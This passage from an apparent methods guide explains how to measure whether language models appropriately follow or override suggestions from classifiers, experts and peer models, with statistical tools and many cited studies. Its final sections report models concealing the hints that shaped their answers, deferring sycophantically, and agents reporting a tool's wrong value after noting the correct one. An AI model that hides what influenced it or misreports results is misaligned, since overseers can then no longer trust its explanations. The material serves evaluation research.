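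Another objection is that measuring belief by how often a model gives an answer could exaggerate the shifts. A model with 60% confidence in an option may choose it nearly every time, so a small change in belief could cause a large change in the sampled answers. But a worthless suggestion shouldn't change the belief at all, so this exaggeration doesn't explain why the average shift was positive when the adviser's accuracy was at chance.

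The objections are stronger against the idea that a receiver should always follow advice according to its stated accuracy. In both experiments, the stated accuracy was made up. Opposite advice always contradicted Gemma 3 12B, which was right about three quarters of the time, so the advice was right only about a quarter of the time whatever the prompt claimed. The predictor's suggestions were right on 44% of Qwen's questions and 40.5% of Gemma 4-E2B's at every stated accuracy. The experiments therefore test whether a receiver uses the information in its prompt, but not whether using it would make more answers correct. A company can test both by stating the classifier's real accuracy on recent messages.

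### Misjudging a source or failing to use the judgement

An experimenter can ask the receiver how reliable it thinks the adviser is, to separate doubt from failure to use reliability. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) did this with news websites in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*. They asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, told them that a named website had given another number, and asked again. The websites' numbers ranged from a third of the true value to three times it, and the 132 websites differed in their reliability ratings.

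The size of the change in a model's answer had almost no correlation with the website's reliability (0.02 to 0.06, with GPT-5 at 0.03). How far a model moves also depends on how far the claim is from its first answer, which probably lowers the correlation. But even in pairs of trials with the same question and the same claim, the more reliable website produced the larger change only 51% to 52% of the time, when chance is 50%. Larger and newer models were better at accepting claims closer to the truth than their own answers, but not at favouring reliable websites.

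In another version, the models rated each website before answering again. Their ratings correlated at 0.41 with the published ratings, so they were partly accurate. The changes in the models' answers correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings but only 0.09 with the published ones. Misjudged reliability therefore explains part of the problem. The researchers treat the gap between 0.46 and 1 as a failure to apply the ratings. That is too strict, because even a model that applied its ratings perfectly would change its answer by different amounts on different questions.

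A model might reasonably discount a user's report of what a website said, so the researchers also presented the claim to GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini as one the model had verified through a web search, or as a retrieved snippet. The results were similar. The study still has a weakness, because the researchers assigned the numbers to websites at random, and a website's general rating may be a poor guide to whether it has a particular statistic right.

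To apply the same approach to a classifier, the analyst can also ask the receiver how often it thinks the classifier is right, and use the answer in place of *r* in the benchmark. If the shift then matches the benchmark, the receiver is using its estimate consistently, and a better description of the classifier might be enough to improve the receiver's decisions.

### Human experts and other models

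A source's name can imply how reliable it is, even without an accuracy figure. Bajaj and Tiganj credited the same answers to experts, friends or other language models and measured the shift in Llama 3.3 70B's log-odds on BoolQ. When nine sources agreed on a wrong answer, the average log-odds shift towards it was 7.97 for experts, 3.70 for language models and 2.31 for friends.

Each receiver also got two conflicting answers, one from a person and one from a language model. The receivers changed their answers on only 4% to 13% of questions. When the person was an expert, 81% to 95% of these changes went towards the person's answer, depending on the data set, compared with only 28% to 40% when the person was a friend.

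The researchers interpret this as a bias towards experts, because the answers from every source were right only half the time. But the receivers had no way to know that, and experts usually know more than friends. If nine experts answered independently and each was right 71% of the time, a shift of 7.97 would be correct. For nine language models, a shift of 3.70 would be correct if each was right 60% of the time. Neither accuracy is obviously too high. The experiment is good evidence that these receivers distinguish between sources, but without a known accuracy it can't show that they trust experts too much.

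### Learning reliability from a track record

A track record avoids some of these difficulties because it gives the receiver the evidence itself. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) gave models a history of earlier questions with answers from several other models, called peers. The history didn't show which answers were correct, so the receiver had to judge that as well.

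The *flip* test checks whether a receiver uses the history. One peer is right throughout the history and another is always wrong, but they swap roles on the current question. A receiver that relies on the history should now do much worse. The researchers trained two small models by rewarding correct final answers, and the models' accuracy barely changed in the test when they could read the peers' reasoning. Qwen 2.5-3B went from 86.5% to 81.1% on mathematics and from 86.5% to 89.2% on programming. The models had learned to judge the current answers and ignore the history.

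The researchers then split the task in two. The receiver first writes a profile of each peer from the history alone, then answers the current question with the profiles in place of the history. With this method, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell by more than 40% in the flip test, so it was relying on the record.

They also tested the method on larger models with four peers. In the ordinary setting, the peers were one strong model and three weak ones. In the adversarial setting, one peer was always right and the other three gave plausible wrong answers. For runs where the peers gave only their answers, the table compares accuracy without history to accuracy with a profile that names the most reliable peer. GPQA is a set of difficult science questions, and MMLU-Pro covers many subjects.

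| Receiver and setting | MMLU-Pro, no history | MMLU-Pro, with profile | GPQA, no history | GPQA, with profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, ordinary | 85.6% | 86.7% | 90.0% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, ordinary | 87.8% | 85.6% | 90.0% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.2, adversarial | 85.6% | 88.9% | 92.5% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, adversarial | 91.1% | 96.7% | 90.0% | 100% |

The gains in the adversarial setting suggest that strong models can identify a reliable source from five past rounds. But the evidence is thin, because the tests had only 90 and 40 questions, and the perfect score is four questions better than the score without history. The peers also differed in reliability as much as possible. A company needs to know whether a receiver follows a classifier with 90% accuracy more often than one with 70%, which is a harder distinction.

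A similar test for a single classifier would place 20 of its past labels in the prompt, each with the message and the reference label. In one version the classifier is right on 16 of them, and in the other on 10. The new message and the suggestion stay the same. A receiver that starts with no opinion, considering every accuracy from 0 to 1 equally likely, should expect the classifier to be right with probability

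(past correct labels + 1) / (past labels + 2)

This gives an expected accuracy of 17/22, or 77%, in the first version and 50% in the second. On a two-class task, the suggestion should therefore shift the log-odds by 1.22 in the first version and leave them unchanged in the second. Five past labels, all correct, would justify an expected accuracy of only 86%, so a receiver that trusts such a classifier completely trusts it more than the evidence supports.

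An adviser's record can also show whether its confidence scores, like those in SuperICL's prompts, are too high. If they are, the receiver should treat a score of 0.9 as something lower. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* found that human participants discounted overconfident advisers, but much less than they should have.

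## Sampling error and selection effects

A 95% accurate adviser, as noted earlier, gives only 50 incorrect suggestions in 1,000 messages. The *standard error* of a rate measures how much it would typically vary from one random sample of messages to another:

standard error = √[rate × (1 − rate) / number of items]

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a guide to the statistics of language-model tests, gives the standard error of a proportion p measured on n items as √(p(1 − p)/n). For a follow rate of 50% on 50 incorrect suggestions, the standard error is 7.1 percentage points, so a 95% interval extends about 14 points in each direction. For the same rate on 950 correct suggestions, the standard error is 1.6 points.

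The running example has a milder form of this problem. Its switch gap of 35 points has a standard error of 5.8 points, and 72% of the variance comes from the 100 messages on which only the receiver was right.

### How many messages to collect

Suppose the experimenter wants to detect a 10-point gap between the follow rates on correct and incorrect suggestions. The usual targets are an 80% chance of detecting a real gap and a 5% chance of a false alarm. If both follow rates are near 50% and a share *e* of the suggestions is incorrect, then

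number of items = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.25 / (1 − *e*) + 0.25 / *e*] / 0.10²

With *e* at 5%, this comes to about 4,130 messages. Oversampling the adviser's errors reduces the number of messages the receiver has to label.

| Design | Messages with reference labels | Messages sent to the receiver | Incorrect suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every message | 4,130 | 4,130 | 206 |
| All errors, plus four correct suggestions per error | 4,900 | 1,225 | 245 |
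| All errors, plus one correct suggestion per error | 7,840 | 784 | 392 |

Oversampling reduces the number of calls to the receiver but requires more reference labels, because the experimenter can't find the adviser's errors without them. The middle design is a good compromise, with 70% fewer calls and 19% more labels. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026) uses the same approach on money-laundering data, keeping every illicit transaction and two, four or eight benign ones for each.

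Follow rates within each group, and the gap between them, need no correction afterwards, but overall figures do. Suppose the experimenter keeps all 200 incorrect suggestions in the running example and a random 200 of the 800 correct ones. The receiver would be right on about 62% of these 400 messages. Weighting the two groups by their natural shares recovers the original accuracy:

0.80 × 93.75% + 0.20 × 30% = 81%

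Weighting each message by one divided by its chance of selection (here 4 for a correct suggestion and 1 for an incorrect one) gives the same result. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) traces this method to Horvitz and Thompson (1952).

The best mix of correct and incorrect suggestions depends on the measure. For an overall average, the classical rule described in *TS-Neyman* (2026) is to sample each group in proportion to its size times its standard deviation. With a 95% accurate adviser and the running example's follow rates, this rule would make 9% of the sample incorrect suggestions. For the follow gap, the natural group sizes don't matter, and the best share of incorrect suggestions is about 65%.

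### McNemar's test on rescues and regressions

McNemar's test checks whether rescues outnumber regressions by more than chance would explain. If the final answers were no more accurate than the default, each change that affects correctness would be equally likely to be a rescue or a regression. The exact p-value is therefore twice the probability that a fair coin, tossed once for each rescue or regression, lands heads at least as many times as the larger of the two counts. The calculation excludes unchanged answers and changes from one wrong label to another.

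| Comparison | Rescues | Regressions | Exact p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example, against the receiver's unaided answers | 150 | 40 | below 0.0001 |
| Running example, against the adviser | 60 | 50 | 0.39 |
| SuperICL on MRPC, against RoBERTa | 33 | 18 | 0.049 |
| SuperICL on SST-2, against RoBERTa | 2 | 0 | 0.50 |

Two correct overrides out of two are weak evidence, because a fair coin lands heads twice in a row a quarter of the time. With no regressions, a two-sided sign test needs at least six rescues to give p < 0.05.

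The MRPC result is borderline, and other versions of the test put it on either side of the significance threshold. The library *evalci*, by Chandrahas (2026), uses the exact test for fewer than 25 changes and otherwise a chi-squared approximation, which gives a p-value of 0.050 here. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends the "mid-p" version for tests with 15 to 100 items. This version counts only half the probability of the observed result and would give 0.036. The mismatch between the override counts and the accuracies that Xu and colleagues report matters more than the choice of version. A split of 32 to 20, which would fit the accuracies, gives a p-value of about 0.13.

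Miller's sample-size formula for paired comparisons shows how hard a small gain is to confirm. With two classes and one answer per message, it becomes

number of items = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (share of answers changed − gain²) / gain²

Confirming the 11-point gain over the unaided answers takes about 115 messages. Confirming the 1-point gain over the adviser takes about 8,600, so the 1,000 messages in the running example are too few to show whether the receiver improves on the adviser. Treating the two accuracies as independent instead of paired would raise the 8,600 estimate to about 24,600.

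### Intervals for small counts

The standard-error formula breaks down for small counts. For two successes out of two, it gives a standard error of zero and therefore an interval from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval avoids this. With *p* as the observed rate, *n* as the number of items and *z* = 1.96, it is

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

| Count | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
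|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 overrides right (SuperICL on SST-2) | 100% | 34% to 100% |
| 3 of 8 right (the plant diagnoses that Gemma probably proposed itself) | 37.5% | 14% to 69% |
| 33 of 51 overrides right (SuperICL on MRPC) | 64.7% | 51% to 76% |
| 25 of 50 incorrect suggestions followed | 50% | 37% to 63% |
| 0 of 100 incorrect suggestions followed (the cautious receiver) | 0% | 0% to 3.7% |

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested 95% confidence intervals on simulated data in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. With 100 questions, intervals from the usual formula, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and they did worse with fewer questions. Wilson intervals stayed close to 95%. Miller recommends the usual formula for tests with many questions, so the two recommendations are compatible. The relevant size is the denominator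 of the rate being estimated, so a test with 1,000 messages is large for estimating accuracy but small for estimating the follow rate on errors if there are only 50 of them.

### Repeated answers and shared messages

Drawing 20 answers to each of the 50 messages with incorrect suggestions produces 1,000 answers, but they aren't independent. Suppose the receiver's probability of following varies evenly from 0 to 1 across messages. One draw per message gives the follow rate a standard error of 7.1 points, and 20 draws reduce it to 4.3. Even unlimited draws couldn't reduce it below 4.1, because there are still only 50 messages. Treating the 1,000 answers as independent would give 1.6 points, which is far too small. Miller found a similar problem on a reading test with several questions per passage, where allowing for the grouping tripled the standard error.

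The *bootstrap* handles this by resampling whole messages. The analyst draws messages at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original set, keeping every answer to each drawn message, from all arms and all receivers. The analyst then recalculates the measure. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results is the interval. Ma and Zhang resampled questions this way, keeping the answers from all models and runs together. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does the same with paraphrases of a question, and cites Messing's finding that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

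Ignoring repeats can also make the p-value from McNemar's test far too small. Ma and Zhang's 13 rescues without a regression on science questions would give a p-value of 0.0002 if they were independent. But with four sets of answers per question, the rescues could come from as few as four questions, which would give a p-value of 0.125.

Bootstrap intervals are unreliable when there are few messages. In Arawjo's simulations, they were too narrow for paired right-or-wrong data at every size up to 100 items. They can also shrink to a single value, as some of Ma and Zhang's did, because resampling a sample that has no regressions never produces one. A Wilson interval is better when there are few messages and each has one answer. For small samples with repeated answers, Bowyer and colleagues suggest a Bayesian model that includes the grouping.

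### Selecting on a noisy unaided answer

Many measures first select items by the receiver's unaided answer, for example keeping only those it got right. This creates a bias when answers vary from draw to draw. Suppose a model answers each of a group of messages correctly on 60% of draws, and the experimenter draws one answer per message and keeps the messages answered correctly. A second draw will be wrong on about 40% of those messages even with no suggestion in the prompt, so the model will appear to have given up 40% of its correct answers.

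In a more realistic mix of 1,000 messages, a receiver always gets 400 right, always gets 100 wrong, and gets each of the other 500 right on 60% of draws. Its accuracy is 70%, as in the running example. A second unaided draw loses 120 of the 700 answers that were right (17%) and corrects 120 of the 300 that were wrong (40%). If the receiver then sees suggestions from an adviser whose errors fall at random, but ignores them, it will still appear to switch on 40% of the disputed suggestions that are correct and 17% of those that are incorrect. This produces a switch gap of 23 points without any deference. Net gain and induced following don't have this bias, because they keep all the items and the random gains and losses cancel on average.

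Huang and Zhang (2026) found a related effect in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, which tested models on moral judgements. They sometimes put the answer a model gave less often into the conversation, then had a user object to it. In nine of ten models, a fairly confident objection raised the rate of returning to the usual answer by 32.5 to 76.8 points. The models returned to it largely regardless of what the user said, so most of this movement was not deference to the user.

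One remedy is to draw several unaided answers to each message and keep only the messages that the receiver gets right every time. With five draws, the apparent losses in the mixed example fall from 17% to 3.5%. But this discards almost all the messages on which the receiver is unsure, and a suggestion probably matters most on those. Identical answers also don't prove that the receiver is certain. Huang and Zhang calculate that 21 identical answers are still compatible with a 13% chance of the other answer. If the analyst instead selects messages by the majority answer of five draws and compares that answer with a single final answer, the apparent losses stay at about 18%.

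It is better to use separate draws for selection and comparison. The first draw selects the 700 messages, and a fresh unaided draw, which is right on about 580 of them, becomes the baseline for the final answers. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) also uses separate calls for its evaluation and its reference estimates. The exact-repeat arm described earlier already provides the fresh draw. Subtracting that arm's apparent switch rates of 40% and 17% from the rates measured with suggestions would reduce the false gap to zero without discarding any messages.

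A repeat arm corrects the totals but doesn't identify which messages the suggestion affected. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) compared two versions of a Llama model using one greedy answer and ten sampled answers per question. Comparing the greedy answers flagged 329 questions as changed, but 83 of these showed no reliable change in the sampled answers. It also missed 179 of the 425 questions that had reliably changed.

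Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, used 50 draws per question to compare versions of GPT-5. They counted a question as changed only if the difference was statistically significant and at least 20 points. To check for false alarms, they shuffled the version labels among each question's 100 answers and reran the classification, repeating this 1,000 times. At least 95% of the shuffles produced no false changes, while 12% to 24% of questions changed in the real data. An analyst could shuffle the labels "unaided" and "with suggestion" in the same way, without extra model calls.

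### Pooling tasks with different advisers

Combining tasks can reverse a comparison between two receivers. In this example, both receivers label the same messages in two tasks, and the adviser is 95% accurate on the first task and 60% accurate on the second.

| | Receiver A | Receiver B |
|---|---|---|
| Switches on task 1 (adviser 95% accurate) | 90 of 100 disputed (90%) | 240 of 300 disputed (80%) |
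| Switches on task 2 (adviser 60% accurate) | 120 of 400 disputed (30%) | 40 of 200 disputed (20%) |
| Both tasks pooled | 210 of 500 (42%) | 280 of 500 (56%) |

Receiver A switches more often than B on each task but less often overall, because most of A's disagreements are on the task where both receivers rarely switch. This reversal can occur with any rate restricted to disagreements, but not with the follow rate over all items when both receivers label the same messages. Gupta and colleagues similarly warn that a pooled follow rate changes with the mix of questions the model initially got right and wrong. The analyst should report each task separately or give the tasks the same weights for both receivers. Equal weights give switch rates of 60% for A and 50% for B.

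Pooling can also create a follow gap that exists in neither task. Suppose each task has 1,000 messages, and a receiver follows 90% of suggestions on the first and 30% on the second, whether or not they are correct, so the gap within each task is zero. Pooled, the receiver follows 67% of correct suggestions and 37% of incorrect ones, because most of the correct suggestions come from the task where it follows more. The 30-point gap shows that the receiver relies more on the adviser where the adviser is more accurate, but it doesn't distinguish correct suggestions from incorrect ones within either task.

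### Errors in the reference labels

If the reference label is wrong, a correct override can count as a failure. When the adviser is accurate, even a few wrong reference labels can distort the follow rate on incorrect suggestions. Suppose an adviser is right on 950 of 1,000 messages and staff misfiled 2% of messages at random. About 19 correct suggestions will then look incorrect and one incorrect suggestion will look correct, so about 28% of the 68 apparent errors will be correct suggestions. A receiver that follows 95% of correct suggestions and 50% of incorrect ones will appear to follow 63% of the incorrect ones.

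The distortion is worse if the adviser learned from the same staff's labels and repeats their mistakes. Suppose 30 of the 50 regressions from the adviser's labels in the running example are really cases where the staff and the adviser made the same mistake. The receiver would then have 90 rescues and 20 regressions, so its success rate would be 82% instead of 54.5%, and its net gain would be 7 points instead of 1.

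To check for this, a second person should relabel all the overrides and a random sample of the other messages without seeing the earlier labels. Relabelling only the apparent regressions would favour the receiver, because it could turn failures into successes but never the reverse.

Reference labels from a language model need a similar check. Arawjo found that significance tests on a model's raw scores can produce false positives even when the model agrees closely with people, and recommended estimating the model's bias from a random sample of human labels. Gupta and colleagues used a model to grade free-form answers. When it disagreed with most human annotators, it had almost always marked a correct answer wrong. They argue that this bias largely cancels in their comparisons because it was about equal in every arm. It would not cancel in a success rate, because each correct override that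 the model marked wrong would count as a failure.

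## What these measures can and cannot show about judgement

The receiver in the running example switches on 75% of the disputed suggestions that are right and 40% of those that are wrong, so something is helping it choose, but the rates don't show what. *Judgement* here means using evidence about the item and the adviser to decide when to follow a suggestion. A receiver can produce the same rates by using only one of these kinds of evidence, or by reacting to a cue that is merely correlated with them.

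### Three receivers with identical counts

One possible receiver switches whenever it has low confidence in its own answer. Its confidence is low on 190 of the 300 disputed messages, and the adviser is right on 150 of those. This receiver uses evidence about the message but none about the adviser.

Another receiver relies only on the confidence score that comes with each suggestion. In the earlier example, 180 disputed messages had a high score, and the adviser was right on 150 of them. If the receiver lowers the cut-off slightly and includes ten more messages, all with wrong suggestions, it again makes 150 good switches and 40 bad ones. This receiver could decide when to switch without reading the messages.

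A third receiver switches to the adviser's label when a message is long. Length doesn't make a message a complaint, but this receiver makes more mistakes on long messages. As a result, 190 of the disputed messages are long, and the adviser is right on 150 of them.

All three reach 81% accuracy with a switch gap of 35 points. An experimenter can tell them apart only by neutralising one cue at a time. The table shows the switch gap, in points, that would remain after neutralising each cue, assuming the cues are related only through their link to which model is right.

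| Cue the receiver uses | Adviser's scores shuffled | Only messages with equal own confidence compared | New data where length is unrelated to difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own confidence | 35 | 0 | 35 |
| The adviser's stated confidence | 0 | 35 | 35 |
| Message length | 35 | 35 | 0 |

Real cues overlap, so real results would usually fall between these extremes.

#### Shuffling the stated confidence

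The experimenter shuffles the confidence scores among the disputed messages and leaves the messages and labels unchanged. A receiver that relies on the scores would still switch on 63.3% of these messages, but at random, and its accuracy would fall to 76.3%. Shuffling is a cleaner test than removing the scores, which Xu and colleagues did with SuperICL, because it keeps the prompt's format the same.

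A statement of confidence can change a model's decisions even when it carries no information. Saxena and Upadhyay (2026), in *Nudgeability*, added one sentence to the end of a model's reasoning, saying that the model did or did not feel confident in its answer. The model then either answered or called a tool. Across nine open-weight models and two sets of questions, the rate of tool calls was a median of 20.6 points higher after the sentence of doubt than after the sentence of confidence.

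A median of only 42% of the changed decisions went the right way, towards the tool on questions the model got wrong alone or away from it on questions it got right. Changing decisions at random would have done almost as well, with a median difference of 2 points. This comparison can't detect judgement in a model that follows every added sentence, because such a model changes every decision it can instead of choosing which to change. But most of the models left many decisions unchanged. They also had some information about which questions they would get wrong, since they called the tool slightly more often on those questions without the added sentence. The sentences described the model's own answer, not an adviser's label, so a receiver might react less to a classifier's score.

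#### Comparing the receiver with a fixed threshold

The analyst can check whether a receiver relies on its own confidence by using separate messages to fit a simple rule that switches when the probability of the unaided answer is below a cut-off. If this rule reproduces nearly all the receiver's switches, the data provide no evidence that the receiver is doing anything more. If it doesn't, the analyst can compare how often the receiver switches on right and wrong suggestions among messages with similar confidence.

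Such a receiver is plausible. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) recorded GPT-4o's confidence on 1,000 four-option questions, then repeated the questions with an option to abstain. Confidence predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as question difficulty, the availability of relevant text or the question's meaning and structure did. The researchers also altered the internal activity linked to confidence in Gemma 3 27B. The model abstained 66.5% of the time when they lowered its confidence and 7.0% when they raised it. This is good evidence that confidence can cause a model to answer or abstain. But confidence predicted GPT-4o's individual choices only loosely, and abstaining is not the same as accepting another model's label.

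*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of evidence together. Seven open-weight models could answer a question or consult an expert whose accuracy the prompt stated. All seven consulted more often when they were less confident. But when consulting was free, raising the expert's accuracy from 60% to 95% changed the consultation rate by only −4.3 to +5.6 points. A rule that compared the model's confidence with the expert's accuracy would have raised it by 42 to 72 points. The models therefore resembled the receiver that uses its own confidence and ignores the adviser, although they had to choose before seeing the expert's answer.

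In another test, eight models could request an answer from a real second model. You et al. kept both models' answers fixed and let an expected-score rule choose between them. The rule earned 0.18 to 0.27 points more per question than the models' own choices, where a correct answer was worth 1 point. A rule that used only each model's average accuracy did as well, so confidence on individual questions added nothing. Much of the gain probably came from avoiding penalties for consulting, which had little effect on the models' own choices, rather than from greater accuracy.

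The threshold test also depends on how the analyst measures confidence. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked models how confident they were in an answer and later let them submit or withdraw it. Stated confidence predicted that decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Probabilities calculated from the answer options separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did. An analyst explaining a receiver's switches should therefore try both measures, because a rule based on probabilities alone could miss switches that stated confidence would predict.

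#### Changing the message or the data

The complaint in the first example reads, "Third time I am writing about this. Wonderful service, as ever." Changing the first sentence to "Third time I am ordering from you" turns the message into praise without changing the number of words. If the suggestion is "other" both times, a receiver that uses the message's content should reject it for the original and accept it for the edited version. A receiver that relies on length or on an unchanged confidence score would treat both versions the same. One that relies on its own confidence may also pass this test, because its unaided answer would probably change too. The test therefore doesn't replace the threshold rule.

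Editing only works for features the experimenter has thought of, whereas testing on new data can also reveal reliance on unsuspected ones. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) describes the same problem in programs that predict a language model's errors. If the model makes more mistakes about history than physics, a predictor can do well by recognising the subject. It would then wrongly predict an error on a question about Abraham Lincoln that the model could answer. A fall in the switch gap on new data suggests such reliance but doesn't prove it, because the new messages may also be harder.

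### Grading the outcome or the strategy

Even a receiver with excellent judgement will follow some wrong suggestions. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) distinguishes two ways of grading such decisions in research on people. *Outcome-graded reliance* is appropriate if the person accepts advice that turns out to be right and rejects advice that turns out to be wrong. *Strategy-graded reliance* is appropriate if the person accepts advice whenever the adviser can be expected to do better than the person would.

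The difference between judging decisions by strategy and by outcome is large for the receiver that uses the adviser's confidence. Given those confidence scores, the best strategy is to switch on the 180 messages with a high score and keep the other 120 answers. The receiver follows this strategy in 290 of its 300 decisions, but only 210 decisions have the right outcome, because it makes 40 bad switches and keeps 50 wrong answers.

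Fok and Weld prefer grading by strategy to grading by outcome. They imagine two identical loan applications for which an AI system makes the same recommendation. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so under outcome grading it was right to follow the AI in one case and wrong in the other, though nobody could have told the applications apart. In another example, a person who is right 60% of the time and unsure of an answer accepts advice from an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If the AI happens to be wrong, accepting its advice counts as a mistake under outcome grading, even though it was the right decision in advance.

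Outcome grading has the advantage that the analyst doesn't have to decide what the receiver should have known. Strategy grades depend heavily on that decision. In the running example, if the analyst assumes the receiver could know only that the adviser is right on two thirds of the disagreements, the best strategy is to follow every suggestion. All 110 overrides would then count as mistakes, although 60 of them were right. An analyst could also excuse a poor receiver by assuming that it had very little information. Such assumptions don't change outcome grades, and over many messages good and bad luck tend to cancel.

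Grading each decision by outcome still doesn't measure how good the final answers are. Fok and Weld imagine Avery and Blake, who are right 80% and 50% of the time on a task with 1,000 possible answers. Both can always tell when an AI with 10% accuracy is right. Their reliance on the AI is equally good, but Avery finishes with 82% accuracy and Blake with 55%.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* adds that a yes-or-no grade treats all errors alike, even when the two answers were almost equally likely to be right. The framework also separates wrong beliefs about the adviser from poor decisions based on correct beliefs, which may need different remedies. Showing a receiver the adviser's accuracy on past items may correct wrong beliefs, but it won't help a receiver that already knows the accuracy and still chooses badly.

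### Reacting to evidence and acting well on it

*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) uses 324 scenarios in which a language model works with an imperfect partner and makes three decisions in a row. The prompt states how reliable the partner may be, how that reliability can change and what each action costs, so the researchers could calculate the best action at every step.

In one scenario, the model has to complete three jobs, the first and last of the same type. It can delegate each job to the partner or pay for a backup that always succeeds. The partner has a 70% chance of being good at this type of job. It succeeds 90% of the time if it is good and 30% if it isn't. If the partner succeeds on the first job, the chance that it is good rises to 87.5%. A software change that may alter its ability then lowers this to 72.5%. Delegating the last job now has an expected cost of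 3.18, compared with 3.50 for the backup, so delegation is better. If the partner fails on the first job, the expected cost of delegating the last one is 5.88, so the backup is better. The middle job is of a different type, so its result should not affect the choice for the last job.

Chu and Huang also wrote 36 pairs of histories that differed in the evidence about the partner. The best action changed between the two histories in 31 pairs and stayed the same in the other five.

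| Model | Changed or kept its choice as it should | Chose the best action in both histories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36 of 36 | 36 of 36 (100%) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 36 of 36 | 35 of 36 (97.2%) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 36 of 36 | 34 of 36 (94.4%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 36 of 36 | 31 of 36 (86.1%) |

All four models would have received a perfect score if the experiment had measured only whether their choices changed. In one pair, the best action was to keep the standard contract after the partner passed a check and to use a more expensive performance contract after the partner failed. Gemini and Sonnet chose the performance contract after a pass and an even more protective one after a failure. Their choices changed in the right direction, but they paid for too much protection both times.

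The same two models also paid for unnecessary tests of the partner. In 32 scenarios where the best first step was to skip the test, Sonnet paid for one in 29 and Gemini in 26, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Across all seven models, 61 of the 108 unnecessary tests could not have reduced later costs, so they would not have helped even if they had been free. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three steps in 314 of the 324 scenarios, so a language model can do this kind of task almost perfectly.

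To separate beliefs from decisions, the researchers gave the models the exact probabilities of the partner's possible states in 24 scenarios. Where the earlier steps were identical, GPT-6 Luna corrected four decisions and got three new ones wrong, and Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six and got five new ones wrong. Correct beliefs were therefore not enough for these two models to make correct decisions. A study by You et al. found an error that no belief could justify: at the highest cost, consulting the expert always earned less than answering alone, even if the expert was right and the model wrong, yet the seven main models still consulted on 20.8% to 94.1% of trials.

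Chu and Huang's scenarios state all the relevant rules. A good score therefore shows that a model can apply stated probabilities and costs, but it doesn't show that the model can estimate a real classifier's reliability from messages. Each model also played each scenario only once, and the 36 pairs are too few to rank the models closely. Sonnet's score of 86.1%, for example, has a 95% interval from 71.3% to 93.9%.

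Suppose a receiver is 85% confident that one of the company's messages is a complaint, and the classifier labels it "other". If the classifier is equally accurate on both labels, the probability of "other" should be 61% when its accuracy is 90%, and 21% when its accuracy is 60%. A receiver that switches only in the first case reacts sensibly to the difference in accuracy. It also makes the best choice both times if the two kinds of error are equally bad. But if a missed complaint is five times as bad as a false alarm, the receiver should switch only when the probability of "other" is above the 83.3% threshold calculated earlier, so it should keep "complaint" in both cases.

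### Whether stated reasons help

Models often leave out what influenced them when they explain an answer, so asking the receiver to explain itself is not a reliable substitute for these tests. In *Unspoken Hints*, Marioriyad, Adim and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Flash difficult problems with and without a suggested answer, and checked whether the written reasoning acknowledged the suggestion. On competition mathematics, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 17.5% to 70.8% when the prompt contained the correct answer in a line marked as restricted data, but only 3.1% of its responses acknowledged the line. These percentages cover all responses, including those that would have been right anyway, but accuracy rose so much that about half of all answers must have changed without acknowledgement.

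The form of the suggestion also mattered. When the prompt said a professor had given the correct answer, Gemini acknowledged it in none of its responses if the prompt stated the number, and in 78% if the prompt gave a short calculation that produced the number. This is probably because the model had to work through the calculation in its reasoning. Both models are old, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones.

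The measured rate at which models acknowledge a hint also depends on the grader. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) collected 10,276 cases in which one of 12 open-weight models changed its answer to match a wrong hint. One grader searched the reasoning for set phrases and passed the remaining cases to a panel of three language models. The other, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning treated the hint as a reason for the answer. For *sycophancy* hints, which appeal to a model's tendency to agree with someone's opinion, the acknowledgement rate was 97.3% with the first grader and 53.9% with the second.

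The two graders disagreed on 885 of the 2,034 sycophancy cases, and in 883 of these only the phrase search and panel found an acknowledgement. Much of the difference comes from reasoning that mentions the hint without presenting it as a reason. The stricter standard, which doesn't count such mentions, is more useful for measuring deference, because reasoning that mentions a suggestion but gives other reasons for adopting it can still mislead the reader. But one model's verdict isn't a reliable standard either. The choice of grader moved Qwen3.5-27B from first to seventh among the 12 models across all types of hint.

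Stated reasons are still useful as hypotheses to test. If a receiver writes that it rejected a label because the classifier's confidence was low, the experimenter can raise the score and run the message again. If the receiver still rejects the label, low confidence was probably not necessary for the decision. Reasoning can also show that a model noticed a problem, as with the agents that wrote down the correct value and then reported the tool's wrong one.

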